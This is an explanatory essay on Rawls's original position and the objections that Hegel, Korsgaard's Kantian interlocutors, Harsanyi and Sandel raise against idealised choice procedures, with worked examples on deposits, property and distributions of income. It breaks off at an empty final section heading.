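# Hegelian and communitarian objections to idealised choice procedures such as Rawls's original position

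## How the original position works

An idealised procedure is a way of justifying values by asking what people would choose under specified hypothetical conditions. The best-known example in modern political philosophy is the original position, an imagined situation in which representatives of free and equal citizens agree on principles of justice without knowing anyone's social position, talents or values. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) set it out at length in 1971. Critics who drew on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel replied that a choice made in such ignorance leaves out the attachments, practices and shared history that give values their content and authority. Different critics object to different parts of the procedure.

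Rawls's subject is what he calls the basic structure of society: the political constitution, the economic system with its rules of property, and the family. These institutions shape what people can expect from life, and everyone is born into some position within them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) adapts the idea of a social contract from Locke, Rousseau and Kant. The people in his contract agree on principles for judging constitutions, economies and laws, rather than agreeing to enter a society or set up a government. He says that no such agreement ever took place.

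### The parties and the veil

Rawls calls the imagined choosers the parties. They are characters in a thought experiment, distinct from actual citizens, and have only the knowledge and motives he gives them. They have equal standing, so each may propose principles and offer reasons. In later writings he increasingly described them as trustees who act for citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that a trustee who sacrificed a beneficiary to please another trustee would be failing in his duty. The parties are therefore mutually disinterested, meaning that each tries to do as well as possible for the person represented and gives no weight to how the others fare. Rawls does not infer that people are selfish. A party may represent a parent or a devout believer, whose aims may have little to do with their own comfort.

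The veil of ignorance limits what the parties know. No party knows the class, race, sex, intelligence or strength of the person they represent, or that person's temperament, including any dislike of risk. Nor does any party know the person's conception of the good, which is a view of what makes a life worth living and includes attachments and religious or moral beliefs. The parties also don't know how rich their society is, how it is governed, what its culture has achieved, or which generation they belong to. They do have general knowledge of economics, psychology and the basis of social organisation. They also know that they live in what Rawls, following David Hume, calls the circumstances of justice, where resources are moderately scarce and people with different plans of life make conflicting claims on them.

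Impartiality alone does not require so much ignorance. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi had proposed a thinner veil, under which the chooser knows everyone's preferences and is ignorant only of which person he will be. Von Platz (2017) explains in *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory* that such a chooser selects principles that maximise average utility. Rawls hides preferences as well, because people form them under the institutions that the principles are supposed to judge. In a segregated society, for example, many citizens may want segregation, and a procedure that gave their wish equal weight with every other would carry the injustice into its result. Communitarian critics later focused on this decision to hide what people value as well as who they are.

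### What the parties want and what they choose from

The parties do not know the aims they are meant to advance, so Rawls has them choose on the basis of primary goods, which he assumes every citizen wants whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The social bases of self-respect are the features of institutions that give people confidence that others respect them and that their plans are worth pursuing. The parties prefer more primary goods to fewer and feel no envy, so they consider only the absolute size of a share. Rawls grants that some people may, for religious reasons, not want more wealth once the veil lifts, but replies that nobody has to accept the larger share. Critics doubt that this makes the list neutral between ways of life. From 1980, Rawls also based the list on two "moral powers", the capacity to form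 and revise a conception of the good and the capacity for a sense of justice, both of which the parties want citizens to be able to develop.

The parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice that Rawls draws largely from the history of philosophy. It includes his own two principles, utilitarianism, which would maximise the satisfaction of desires, and perfectionism, which would have institutions promote human excellence. The parties compare the entries in pairs until they have a ranking. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sets five formal conditions for a place on the list. A principle must be general, with no proper names in it. It must apply to everyone, and everyone must be able to know publicly that it governs their society. It must rank conflicting claims, and there must be no higher standard to which anyone can appeal against it. These conditions exclude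 the rule that everyone is to serve Pericles, which contains a name, and the rule that all may pursue their own interests as they please, which ranks no claim above any other. They exclude none of the traditional theories of justice, however, so the choice among those theories depends on the veil of ignorance and the parties' interests. Rawls adds that the argument is always relative to the list, and that a different list would in general require a different argument.

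Agreement must be unanimous. This rule would settle only a few obvious cases among people with full information. Behind the veil, the parties can easily agree because they have the same information and are equally rational, so the same arguments convince them all. One could work out what they would agree to by following the reasoning of one party picked at random. Nobody bargains, because a party holding out for better terms would not know which terms were better. For the same reason, a single reader can enter the original position at any time by arguing for principles without using the excluded facts.

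### The two principles and the four stages

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. In his provisional wording, the first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties compatible with a similar scheme for others. The second requires social and economic inequalities to be to everyone's advantage and attached to positions open to all. The basic liberties include the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, the right to hold personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest. They have priority, so no gain in income can compensate for the loss of one. "Everyone's advantage" is vague, because many unequal arrangements improve on equality for everybody. Rawls makes it precise with the difference principle, which requires economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

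Rawls illustrates the difference principle by comparing entrepreneurs with unskilled labourers. Suppose, in an invented example, that equal shares would give everyone an income of 10. One scheme of incentives pays entrepreneurs 30 and, because their firms become more productive, raises labourers' income to 12. A second scheme pays entrepreneurs 50 and labourers 11. Everyone gains from either scheme, but the difference principle selects the first because labourers earn more under it. If the two classes are the same size, a utilitarian who measured satisfaction by income would prefer the second, since an entrepreneur and a labourer together receive 61 under it and 42 under the first.

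Any of the parties may represent the worst-off citizen, so none has a reason to accept a lasting loss in order that others can enjoy a larger total. Rawls defends religious liberty in the same way. A party who let the dominant faith suppress the others, hoping to represent one of its members, would be gambling with convictions that people regard as absolutely binding. In its pure form, this caution is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Critics dispute whether ignorance alone justifies such caution.

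These principles are too general to determine which laws a particular country should pass. *The four-stage sequence* (2014), an entry in Mandle and Reidy's *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, describes how Rawls makes them more definite by thinning the veil of ignorance in steps. The original position is the first stage. At the second, delegates to an imagined constitutional convention learn general facts about their society, such as its size, institutions and level of economic development, but nothing about themselves. Imagined legislators then use the same general facts to choose laws and economic policies. At the last stage, judges, officials and citizens apply and follow the rules with every fact available. The equal liberties chiefly govern the constitution, and the difference principle applies at the legislative stage. The sequence is a way of reasoning about institutions and does not describe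 how real assemblies behave. Where the delegates could have chosen any of several constitutions, Rawls counts each of them as equally just. A society's particular circumstances therefore enter his theory only after the parties have settled the principles, which a Hegelian will think is too late.

### Why the ignorance, and what checks the set-up

Rawls hides so much from the parties because he wants the fairness of the starting point to carry over to the result. We can judge some outcomes by an independent standard, such as whether the slices of a cake are equal, but others are fair only because the procedure was fair. The winner of an honest lottery, for example, holds the prize fairly, whoever they are. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice and wants the choice of principles to work in the same way, so he excludes knowledge that would bias it. A man who knew that he was rich might propose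 that taxes for welfare are unjust, and would probably propose the opposite if he knew that he was poor.

In a note, Rawls discusses a puzzle from R. B. Braithwaite that shows what goes wrong when the parties can exploit their bargaining advantages. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide the evenings. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, whereas Luke would rather neither played. Matthew therefore has the stronger threat, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objects that the calculation lacks a morally acceptable starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same fault in John Locke's social contract, whose members know their sex and how much property they have. Most of them could rationally give up an equal political voice in return for the benefits of political society, and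 only men with property would then vote.

If the result depends on the starting point, the description of the starting point needs to be justified. Rawls writes openly that "we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." To avoid plain circularity, he uses reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. He begins with weak conditions that most people accept, for instance that nobody should be able to tailor principles to his own case. He then compares the principles that follow with firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where the two conflict, one may change the description of the original position or give up the conviction, since every belief remains open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* separates narrow equilibrium,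 in which a person's initial beliefs cohere, from wide equilibrium, in which they still cohere after the person has considered the main rival theories.

Rawls builds the procedure from convictions that he thinks his readers already have, not from pure reason, so critics must do more than show that pure reason yields nothing definite about justice. In a later essay, *Justice As Fairness*, he denied that the theory needs claims to universal truth or claims about the essential nature of persons. Von Platz accepts the consequence that the argument from the veil has force only for people who already share its assumptions, and gives a utilitarian or a socialist who rejects them no independent reason to change sides. A communitarian can read this as an admission that the justification comes from shared practice. Rawlsians answer that arranging convictions so that they can correct one another does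 more than repeat them. For example, people who are sure that discrimination is wrong but unsure how to distribute wealth may find that the principles that fit their view of discrimination also settle how wealth should be distributed.

### Kant, Hegel and the communitarians

The original position descends from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a test of conduct which in one formulation asks whether one could will one's principle of action as a universal law. In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. He must ask what would happen if everyone in need did the same. Nobody would believe such promises, so he could not borrow money by making one. He therefore may not act on his plan. The imperative is categorical because it applies to people whatever they want. Rawls claims the same standing for his principles,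 because deriving them assumes no particular aims beyond the desire for primary goods. In the revised edition he adds that the veil is already implicit in Kant's test, because we must suppose that someone who imagines his principle as a law of nature does not know his own place in that world. But Kant's man tests a single principle of his own, whereas the parties agree together on terms for a whole society. Rawls also denies that generality and universality are enough to support a moral theory, so he relies on the parties' interests and facts about society as well.

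Hegel (1770–1831) thought that Kant had described only part of moral life. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he contrasts morality (*Moralität*) with ethical life (*Sittlichkeit*). Morality is the standpoint of an individual who tests duties by private reflection. Ethical life consists of the family, economic and political institutions in which duties have definite content and people can find themselves free. A parent who gets up at night for a sick child does not usually derive the duty from a test. The duty comes with being a parent, and a parent who identifies with that role does not feel it as an outside restriction. Hegel regards the right of individuals to see for themselves that a demand is justified as an achievement of the modern world, and he thinks good institutions respect it. But he denies that reflection detached from those institutions can determine what people's duties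 are.

In the 1980s four philosophers used related ideas to criticise Rawls. Michael Sandel argued that some commitments are constitutive attachments, ties that partly make a person who they are, so that a chooser without them would not be a recognisable self. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that standards of justice make sense only within a tradition of argument and practice. Charles Taylor held that people judge from within a shared language and framework of interpretation and cannot begin political thought by stepping outside it. Michael Walzer argued that the just distribution of a good, such as medical care or public office, depends on what that good means to the members of a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* traces much of this to Aristotle and Hegel, and sorts the claims into those about method, the self and the value of community. It also notes that others,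 usually critics, called the four communitarians, and that none of them offered a grand communitarian theory to replace liberalism.

### The general objection in premises

No single critic states the whole case in this form, but the criticisms combine into one argument:

1. A test that abstracts from particular institutions and practices cannot yield definite principles unless it borrows content from them. The target is the test itself, meaning the formal conditions and the veil as a means of selecting principles.
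2. A person's attachments partly make that person who they are, so a chooser who knows of none cannot choose as, or for, an actual person. The target is the parties.
3. The goods that the parties pursue serve some ways of life better than others. The target is the account of the parties' interests, above all the list of primary goods.
4. Standards of justice belong to particular traditions and depend on what goods mean within them. The target is the claim to judge every society from one standpoint, and with it the veil over history and culture.
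5. Principles bind and move people through relationships and institutions in which they actually live, and an agreement that nobody made cannot take their place. The target is the step from the parties' choice to the obligations of real citizens.
6. Therefore, the fact that the parties would choose certain principles does not by itself give those principles definite content or authority over actual people.

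The conclusion covers two separate failures, and a critic may allege one without the other. The parties' choice could be definite but give living citizens no reason to comply, or it could be too indefinite to decide between rival principles, even if citizens were willing to obey whatever it produced. A critic can make either objection and still accept the principles that Rawls reaches. Hegel, for example, defends private property and the free choice of occupation, and he can accept many liberal institutions while denying that an imagined choice justifies them.

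## Hegel's charge that an abstract test has no content

Hegel's best-known objection to Kant is that the categorical imperative is empty. He published it three times in about twenty years, each time using an example about property, as Kant had done. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a man who has resolved to increase his wealth by every safe means. The man is holding money for someone who has died and left no record of it, so he could keep it without being caught. He asks whether there could be a law allowing everyone to deny having received a deposit when nobody can prove it. Kant answers that such a law would destroy itself because people would stop making deposits.

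Hegel first replied in his 1802–03 essay on natural law. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard 1985) quotes H. B. Acton's summary of the essay. On Acton's account, Hegel accepts that deposits would disappear if everyone kept what was entrusted to them, but sees no contradiction in a world without deposits. That world conflicts only with a world that has them. To make this conflict an objection, Kant must assume that people want there to be deposits, and with them the system of property. Hegel thinks the interesting question is why there should be property at all, and he finds no answer in Kant.

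### Property and its absence

In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), Hegel extends the argument from deposits to property as a whole. He asks whether there ought to be property, leaving aside its usefulness. The rule that things have owners is consistent, but so are the rules that nothing has an owner and that everything belongs to everyone, with each person taking what he needs or an equal share. All of these rules pass a test that only requires a law not to contradict itself.

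A defender of the test might look harder for a contradiction in common ownership, and Hegel tries this himself. People who plan their lives cannot leave their needs to chance, so a community without private property has to meet those needs in some regular way. If it gives each person what he needs, the shares are unequal, although the members regard one another as equals. If it gives equal shares, they no longer match anyone's needs, and meeting needs was the purpose of sharing. But Hegel finds similar conflicts in private property. Ownership gives a lasting status to things that exist to be used up. It also depends on recognition from everyone else, which puts the owner on the same level as the people he excludes. Private property and common ownership are both consistent when we state them simply, and both run into conflict when we develop them, so the test does not favour one over the other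 at either stage.

These conflicts are not strictly logical contradictions, and a supporter of either system could try to resolve them. But Hegel's main point doesn't depend on them. He observes that consistency is only a formal requirement in questions of fact, since a false account can also be consistent, and that it would be odd if consistency could settle more in ethics.

Hegel then returns to the deposit. If I keep it, he argues, I stop regarding it as someone else's, and it is consistent to keep what I do not regard as someone else's. When I give a present, I change my view in the other direction, from "mine" to "yours", and nobody accuses me of contradicting myself. Hegel would accept that an owner may give his own things away, whereas a man holding a deposit has no power to make it his. But this difference comes from the rules of property, and someone who checked only for consistency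 would miss it.

Hegel goes on to claim that anyone who begins to test whether he should return the deposit is already on an immoral track. His model is Sophocles' Antigone, for whom the divine laws simply exist and nobody knows where they came from. This claim is much stronger than the charge of emptiness, and it would protect a bad law as well as a good one. But in the next chapter Hegel describes how Antigone's world breaks apart, and later, in the *Philosophy of Right*, he says the subject's highest right is to recognise only what their own insight finds rational. One can therefore accept the emptiness objection without accepting that it is wrong to question established duties.

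The *Philosophy of Right* contains the best-known version of the objection. Hegel praises Kant for basing duty on the will's power to determine itself, and agrees that people should do their duty for its own sake. But every action has a particular content and aim, so a person who wants to do his duty has to ask what it is. Hegel can offer only two answers at this stage of the book, to do what is right and to promote one's own and other people's welfare, and neither follows from the bare idea of duty.

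In §135 Hegel concludes that the test fails in two ways. Nobody can derive particular duties from the requirement to be consistent, and the requirement supplies no criterion for judging a duty proposed on other grounds. He writes that there is no contradiction in the absence of property, the non-existence of a particular nation or family, or even the death of the whole human race. Theft and murder become contradictory once we have established on other grounds that property and life deserve respect, because "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something." A lecture note printed with the paragraph adds that Kant's formula would be admirable if we already had definite principles of conduct.

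Hegel's treatment of theft illustrates the content he thinks is missing. In his view, a starving man has a right to steal bread, because he would otherwise lose his life and with it all his rights, while the owner loses a single possession. Saint Crispin, who stole leather to make shoes for the poor, acted wrongly despite his good intention. Hegel distinguishes the cases by appealing to the purpose of property. Property gives a person's freedom an outward form, so the right to it cannot outweigh the whole existence of a free being.

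### Where Kantians find the contradiction

Korsgaard's paper is largely about what sort of contradiction Kant had in mind. She compares three answers, and each leads to a different reply to Hegel.

According to the logical reading, an action fails the test if it would be inconceivable for everyone to do it. A defender of this reading can reply that the contradiction lies between the man's plan and the law he wills, and not, as Hegel supposed, within the idea of a society without deposits. The man plans to keep a deposit, which requires that people make deposits, but he also wills a law under which nobody would make them. Hegel accused Kant of covertly assuming that people make deposits, but that assumption is already part of the man's plan.

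F. H. Bradley, a British philosopher influenced by Hegel, made the opposite complaint, that the test condemns too much. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so charity would seem as self-defeating as theft. Korsgaard answers that Bradley has misdescribed the maxim (Kant's word for the principle on which a person acts). The maxim is to help those who need it, and people can hold it consistently even if nobody needs help.

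She thinks violence is a more serious problem for the logical reading. Deposits and promises are practices, and a practice dies out if everyone breaks its rules. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible however many people do it. Adapting an example from Paul Dietrichson, she imagines a parent who kills infants who cry more than average at night, in order to get enough sleep. We can easily conceive of a world in which every parent did this. Dietrichson proposed that such a law is conceivable but that nobody could will it, which is a separate test in Kant. But Kant uses that test for duties such as helping others, which leave people some latitude and which the state may not enforce, whereas the duty not to murder leaves no such latitude and the state may enforce it.

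The teleological reading avoids this problem by assigning purposes to actions and instincts. For example, the purpose of promising might be to create trust, and the purpose of self-love to preserve life. If everyone made false promises, promising would then be badly suited to its purpose. H. J. Paton's version tests whether a maxim could belong to a harmonious system of human purposes. Korsgaard points out that Hegel's objection applies here too. A man who is about to kill himself need not care whether self-love serves its purpose well, and Paton has to assume that a harmonious system needs promises.

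Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, on which the contradiction lies in what the agent is trying to do. Someone who wills an end regards himself as the cause that will bring it about, and so also wills the available means. He therefore contradicts himself if he relies on a means while also willing a world in which that means would not work. To apply the test, he imagines that his proposed action has become the standard way of achieving his purpose. Kant's example of a false promise made to get money fails the test because such promises would then bring in no money.

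The deposit case works the same way. The man wants to get richer by keeping what other people entrust to him. If this were a standard way of getting rich, nobody would entrust goods to anyone without proof, and he would have nothing to keep. His plan succeeds only because other people are honest. This explains what is wrong with the plan better than logical impossibility does, because it identifies the man as a cheat. But Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text and that Korsgaard misunderstands the role of purposes in his argument. Korsgaard says that Kant's wording supports all three readings, and she defends hers mainly on philosophical grounds.

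The practical reading does not fully answer Hegel's objection, because its verdict depends on the agent's purpose. Suppose a man believes nobody should own anything, and keeps a deposit to discourage people from making deposits. If everyone did as he does, the practice would end and he would have what he wanted. To show that he wrongs the depositor, a Kantian has to argue that the depositor was entitled to the money, which requires a justification of property. We can use Korsgaard's test to condemn someone who exploits an institution while relying on others to keep it going, but not to determine whether the institution ought to exist. This limit matters for Rawls because he asks which institutions a society should have.

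A Kantian could fill the gap by adding more to the idea of a rational will, such as a concern for everyone's welfare or for secure possession. Korsgaard explains that this would be risky because Kant wants to show that a rational person must be moral, and his argument would be circular if he defined rationality in moral terms from the start. She is answering John Stuart Mill, who complained that Kant shows only that nobody would choose the results of universal immorality. Hegel presents Kantians with much the same dilemma, since the test settles too little unless they add moral assumptions, and if they add them it no longer derives morality from reason alone.

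### What Hegel was objecting to

Kantians often reply that the categorical imperative was never meant to generate duties by itself. It is used to test maxims that people bring from their own circumstances. Sally Sedgwick, in *Metaphysics and Morality in Kant and Hegel*, argues that Hegel knew this. He also knew that a Kantian must study the facts of a case before she can formulate her maxim, and that Kant thought people become moral only with the help of education, a just constitution and even their natural desires. On Sedgwick's reading, Hegel's target is the assumption that the form of reason can be separated from its content. Kant claims that the moral law is valid for every rational being because it rests on no particular view of human nature or of what is worth pursuing. Hegel replies that such a law will not narrow down what is permissible, and that any law that does so already relies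 on some conception of freedom and its conditions.

If Sedgwick is right, adding detail to the maxims does not answer Hegel, since the detail does not change the supposedly pure law. But the objection then depends on Hegel's wider view that reason has no fixed nature outside history, which many people who doubt Kant's test would not accept. Sedgwick adds that Hegel does not draw the conservative conclusion that laws are valid because they exist.

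Allen Wood, an American scholar of both philosophers, takes the charge more directly, as a claim that universalising a maxim cannot separate right from wrong, and he has considerable sympathy with it. In *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999) he argues that the formula of universal law is inadequate on its own, and that critics should look to Kant's other formulas, above all the requirement to treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard likewise notes that Kant mostly reasons from humanity when he explains particular duties of virtue in his later *Metaphysics of Morals*. The humanity formula is more helpful in the deposit case. If the man lies to the dead depositor's heirs, he manipulates people who could not agree to what he is doing, whatever his purpose. But whether he also robs them depends on whether the money is theirs, so the question about property remains.

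Kenneth Westphal denies that Hegel meant to refute Kant. Alan Thomas (2015) reports in *Rawls and Political Realism* that, on Westphal's interpretation, Kant's ethics would be empty if nobody could fully specify its content, but Hegel thinks that this can be done and does it himself. Hegel's account of ethical life would then complete Kant's theory. Some of Hegel's wording supports this. In §135 he says that Kant's achievement turns into empty formalism if one stays at the standpoint of morality without going on to ethical life, and in the *Phenomenology* he says that testing laws fails when taken in isolation.

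Hegel's use of the word "abstract" also fits Westphal's interpretation. *Hegel and the advent of modernity*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, explains that Hegel calls something abstract when it is separated from the whole to which it belongs. In an early fragment he compares abstract religion to a naturalist's cabinet of dead insects and dried plants. An abstract idea in this sense may be incomplete without being false. Westphal's interpretation is harder to reconcile with Hegel's statement that the test could justify any immoral conduct, which goes well beyond calling it incomplete.

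### Does the charge apply to Rawls?

The charge of pure formalism applies less to Rawls than to Kant, because Rawls does not rely on universality alone. Another argument in Hegel's early essay is more relevant to him. According to Sedgwick, Hegel observed there that philosophers who start from a state of nature tend to find in it whatever their conclusions require. Hobbes wanted an absolute sovereign and found a war of all against all, while Locke wanted a limited government and found people who could largely regulate themselves. Since Rawls adjusts the original position until it yields acceptable principles, we need to know how much of the result comes from the veil of ignorance and how much from what he adds to it.

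To separate the two, suppose a society contains three groups of equal size, and the parties must choose among three distributions of income without knowing which group they represent.

| Distribution | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 45 | 70 | 45 | 20 |

A party who wants the highest average picks A. A party who follows maximin picks B, where the worst-off group receives 30. A third party wants the highest average among distributions that keep everyone above some floor, a rule that groups in laboratory experiments have often chosen. If the floor is 20, this party rejects A and picks C. The three parties choose differently even though they are equally ignorant of their own place.

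John Harsanyi defended the average in papers of 1953 and 1955. He held that to judge a social arrangement morally is to ask how much one would want to live under it with an equal chance of being any of its members. He also accepted the standard theory of rational choice under risk, in which a rational person maximises expected utility, meaning the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. With *n* people, each position has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected utility of a society is

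(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is simply its average utility. If the figures in the table measure utility, A is worth 50, C 45 and B 35. The chance of ending up with 10 counts against A, but the equal chance of 90 more than makes up for it.

Rawls rejects the equal probabilities. His parties cannot tell how many people occupy each position, and he denies that a lack of evidence is a reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely. He also thinks caution is reasonable because the parties can secure a satisfactory minimum, and so care little about gaining more, and because the alternatives include outcomes that hardly anyone could accept, such as the loss of basic liberties. Their choice is also permanent, and they must expect to keep the agreement. People in the first group under A would have to accept 10 for life so that others could have 90, and Rawls doubts that they could do so willingly.

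In a 1975 review of Rawls, Harsanyi replied that maximin is absurd as a rule for living. A New Yorker who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago and keep a tedious one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls agrees that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions and recommends it only for choosing basic institutions, but even there his reasons depend on facts that are missing from the table. They favour B if 30 is enough for a decent life and 10 means hunger, but if 10 is already comfortable, there is little reason to give up the larger sums in A. Maximin also ranks B above a distribution of 29, 100 and 100, although the worst-off group would lose only one unit while others gained a lot. Rawls thinks that well-designed institutions would rarely present such a choice, but this is a claim about how economies work, which the veil does not establish.

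The other two rules also need further assumptions. Harsanyi averages utility rather than money, so his result depends on how much people gain from extra income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, C has the highest average. If the benefit of extra income falls off steeply enough, for instance if utility is minus one divided by the square of income, B does. The floor rule selects A if the floor is 10 and B if it is 25. Rawls objects that anyone who favours a floor must explain where to put it, and he suspects that people who set it by intuition may in practice be using something like the difference principle.

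Hegel's objection therefore still applies in a modest form. Ignorance of one's own position does not by itself select a principle of distribution, because the choice also depends on an attitude to risk, a measure of benefit and a view about what people can reasonably be asked to accept. Harsanyi's veil is thinner than Rawls's, which explains some of their disagreement, but how much to hide is also a decision about what to put into the procedure.

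The stronger claim, that an empty test can justify anything, does not apply here. None of the three rules would choose a distribution of 5, 10 and 15, in which every group does worse than under B. None of them depends on which group receives which share either, so a nobleman could not use them to reserve the 90 for the nobility. The example also does not show where the additional assumptions come from. Rawls gives reasons for his, and a Hegelian who thinks they merely express the outlook of modern democracies has to show this by examining those reasons. Although Rawls and Harsanyi disagree, one of them could still be right.

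Thomas uses Westphal's interpretation to defend Rawls against a related complaint. Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss, whom he calls political realists, object that Rawls applies abstract moral principles to politics with little guidance about history or circumstances. Thomas replies that an abstract theory need not leave gaps if someone can specify it in enough detail to cover the relevant cases. He finds this detail in Rawls's account of a property-owning democracy, a system that spreads the ownership of wealth and capital widely instead of relying on welfare payments afterwards. Thomas concedes that the realists would have a case without it. This is a good answer to the worry that Rawls's principles are too vague to apply. But it does not help the parties choose between A, B and C, because a supporter of the average rule could describe the institutions that would produce A in just as much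 detail.

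## Sandel's objection to a chooser without known ends

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that Rawls's procedure depends on a false picture of what a person is. Leah, an invented example, grew up in an observant Jewish family and now looks after her elderly father. She never agreed to do so, but her religion commands her to honour her parents, and she thinks that caring for him is part of being his daughter. In the original position, the party who represents Leah knows that many people have duties of this kind, but not that she has one. While Hegel asked what a formal test can decide, Sandel asks whether someone who must ignore these facts about Leah can choose on her behalf.

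### A self prior to its ends

Sandel's main argument has four steps:

1. Rawls gives the right priority over the good, and this requires a self that is prior to its ends.
2. A self prior to its ends could not have constitutive attachments.
3. We do have constitutive attachments.
4. Therefore, the standpoint of the original position misdescribes us.

In his review of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) distinguishes two meanings of the priority of the right. It can mean that individual rights outweigh the common good, or that we can justify principles of justice without relying on any particular view of the good life. Sandel accepts that people have rights, and disputes only the claim about justification.

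To see why this claim might require a view of the self, suppose Leah complains that the party who chose for her left out part of who she is. Rawls has a good answer if her capacity to choose her ends is more basic to her than the ends themselves, because the party has then kept what matters most. Near the end of *A Theory of Justice*, he appears to hold this view. He writes that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it", and he describes a moral person as a subject with ends he has chosen.

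Sandel calls this the unencumbered self. In the *Conclusion* to the book's second edition, Sandel (1998) writes that if justice is to be the first virtue, we must regard ourselves as independent of whatever attachments we have at any moment, and always able to stand back and revise them. On this view, Leah has her religion in roughly the way she has a job. She may care about it more than anything else, and she may care about other people more than herself, but she would be the same self without it. Community can be one of her aims, but it cannot be part of who she is.

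Constitutive attachments do not fit this picture. *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, as Partisan Review (1984) quotes it, describes loyalties and convictions whose moral force comes from the fact that living by them is inseparable from understanding ourselves as the particular people we are. Sandel thinks that because of such ties we owe some people more than justice requires or even permits, although we never made an agreement with them. We learn what these ties require of us by reflecting on our history, and we do not choose them from a range of options. He adds that someone incapable of such ties would lack character and moral depth.

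Leah's experience supports the third step, but less directly than it may seem, because an unchosen duty need not be part of anyone's identity. Rawls recognises natural duties, such as the duty to help a stranger in danger, that apply to people whatever they have agreed to. Leah's duty is harder for him to account for because she owes it specifically to her father. A liberal could explain it by his need and her gratitude for her upbringing, without referring to her identity. Leah would probably find that explanation incomplete, and Sandel relies on reactions like hers. He argues that religious duties and obligations of solidarity are hard to dismiss as confusion. It is reasonable to start from such reactions, but doing so makes the third step a claim about how we should interpret moral experience, and a critic can accept the experience while rejecting the interpretation.

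### One mind behind the veil

Sandel also argues that Rawls's theory fails by its own standards. Rawls presents the choice of principles as an agreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main difference between the original position and the impartial standpoints of Hume, Adam Smith and Kant, which represent one person's judgement. But people can bargain only if they want different things or have different things to offer, and discussion is useful only if someone may have noticed what the others missed. The parties have the same information, motives and powers of reasoning, so they cannot bargain and have no reason to discuss the choice.

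Agreeing with someone to do something is different from agreeing that something is true. Two neighbours who agree to share a driveway make commitments to each other, whereas a pupil who agrees that seven is a prime number commits herself to nobody and could have reached the same view alone. Sandel thinks that the parties' agreement is like the pupil's, so what matters is "not what they decide but what they discover." He goes further and claims that, since nothing distinguishes the parties, the original position contains a single subject. If he is right, Rawls is open to his own charge against utilitarians, that they ignore the separateness of persons. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib similarly argues that choosers without particular histories cannot recognise one another as different people.

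Rawls concedes part of this when he says that one party's reasoning is enough to establish what all would choose. But the parties can differ without knowing how they differ. An examiner who marks unnamed scripts cannot tell Leah's from her neighbour's, even though two people wrote them. The parties represent separate citizens, and Rawls has each party ask whether the person it represents could keep the agreement in any position she might turn out to occupy. He therefore takes account of the separateness of persons even though the parties all reason alike.

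The surviving part of Sandel's argument is that the parties' consent does not justify anything by itself. In the chapter *Contract Theory and Justification*, he asks how an exercise in rational choice could give its result moral standing. Rawls later wrote in *Justice As Fairness* that it had been an error, "and a very misleading one", to describe the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice. The parties choose rationally, but only within moral restrictions that Rawls builds into their situation.

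### Talents as a common asset

The other internal argument concerns the difference principle. Suppose Leah is also a gifted engineer. Rawls holds that nobody deserves their natural talents, or the fortunate upbringing that allowed them to develop those talents. He says the difference principle amounts to an agreement to regard the distribution of talents as a common asset. Sandel replies that if Leah doesn't deserve her talent, it doesn't follow that society does, since perhaps nobody does.

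Sandel takes up the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's complaint that Rawls would use some people as means to the welfare of others, which a follower of Kant should not allow. Rawls might answer that society would be using Leah's talents and not Leah, but this answer separates her from yet more of what makes her recognisable. Sandel sees one way out, which is for Leah and the people who benefit from her work to belong to a community that is part of who each of them is. They would then not simply be others to her, and the owner of the talents would be a "we". But a self that is prior to its ends cannot belong to a community in this sense. In *Possession, Desert, and Distributive Justice*, Sandel concludes that we cannot be both people for whom justice comes first and people for whom the difference principle is just.

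Sandel's argument depends on the idea of ownership. In a passage from his book quoted in First Things' *Difference Principle*, he describes a person as "merely the guardian or repository" of their talents. However, the sentence from Rawls that Sandel is interpreting mentions the distribution of talents, not the talents themselves, and Rawls insisted on this distinction in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). People's abilities differ, and Rawls's idea is that a society can arrange its economy so that everyone gains from the differences. Leah keeps her talent, and her basic liberties include the free choice of occupation, so nobody may force her to be an engineer. The difference principle governs the institutions that determine what she can earn, such as property law and taxation. She can regard its terms as a fair return for other people's cooperation without feeling about those people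 as she does about her father.

Sandel's requirement would also be hard to meet. Few citizens of a large country feel so deeply defined by their membership of it that they think their talents belong to everyone, and it would be strange if helping the poor became unjust for that reason. In his 1994 review, Sandel also says that he finds Rawls's arguments for the principle convincing. He can still argue that people will not willingly share on such terms without some sense of common membership, but this is a claim about motivation and does not show that the theory contradicts itself.

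### The original position as a device

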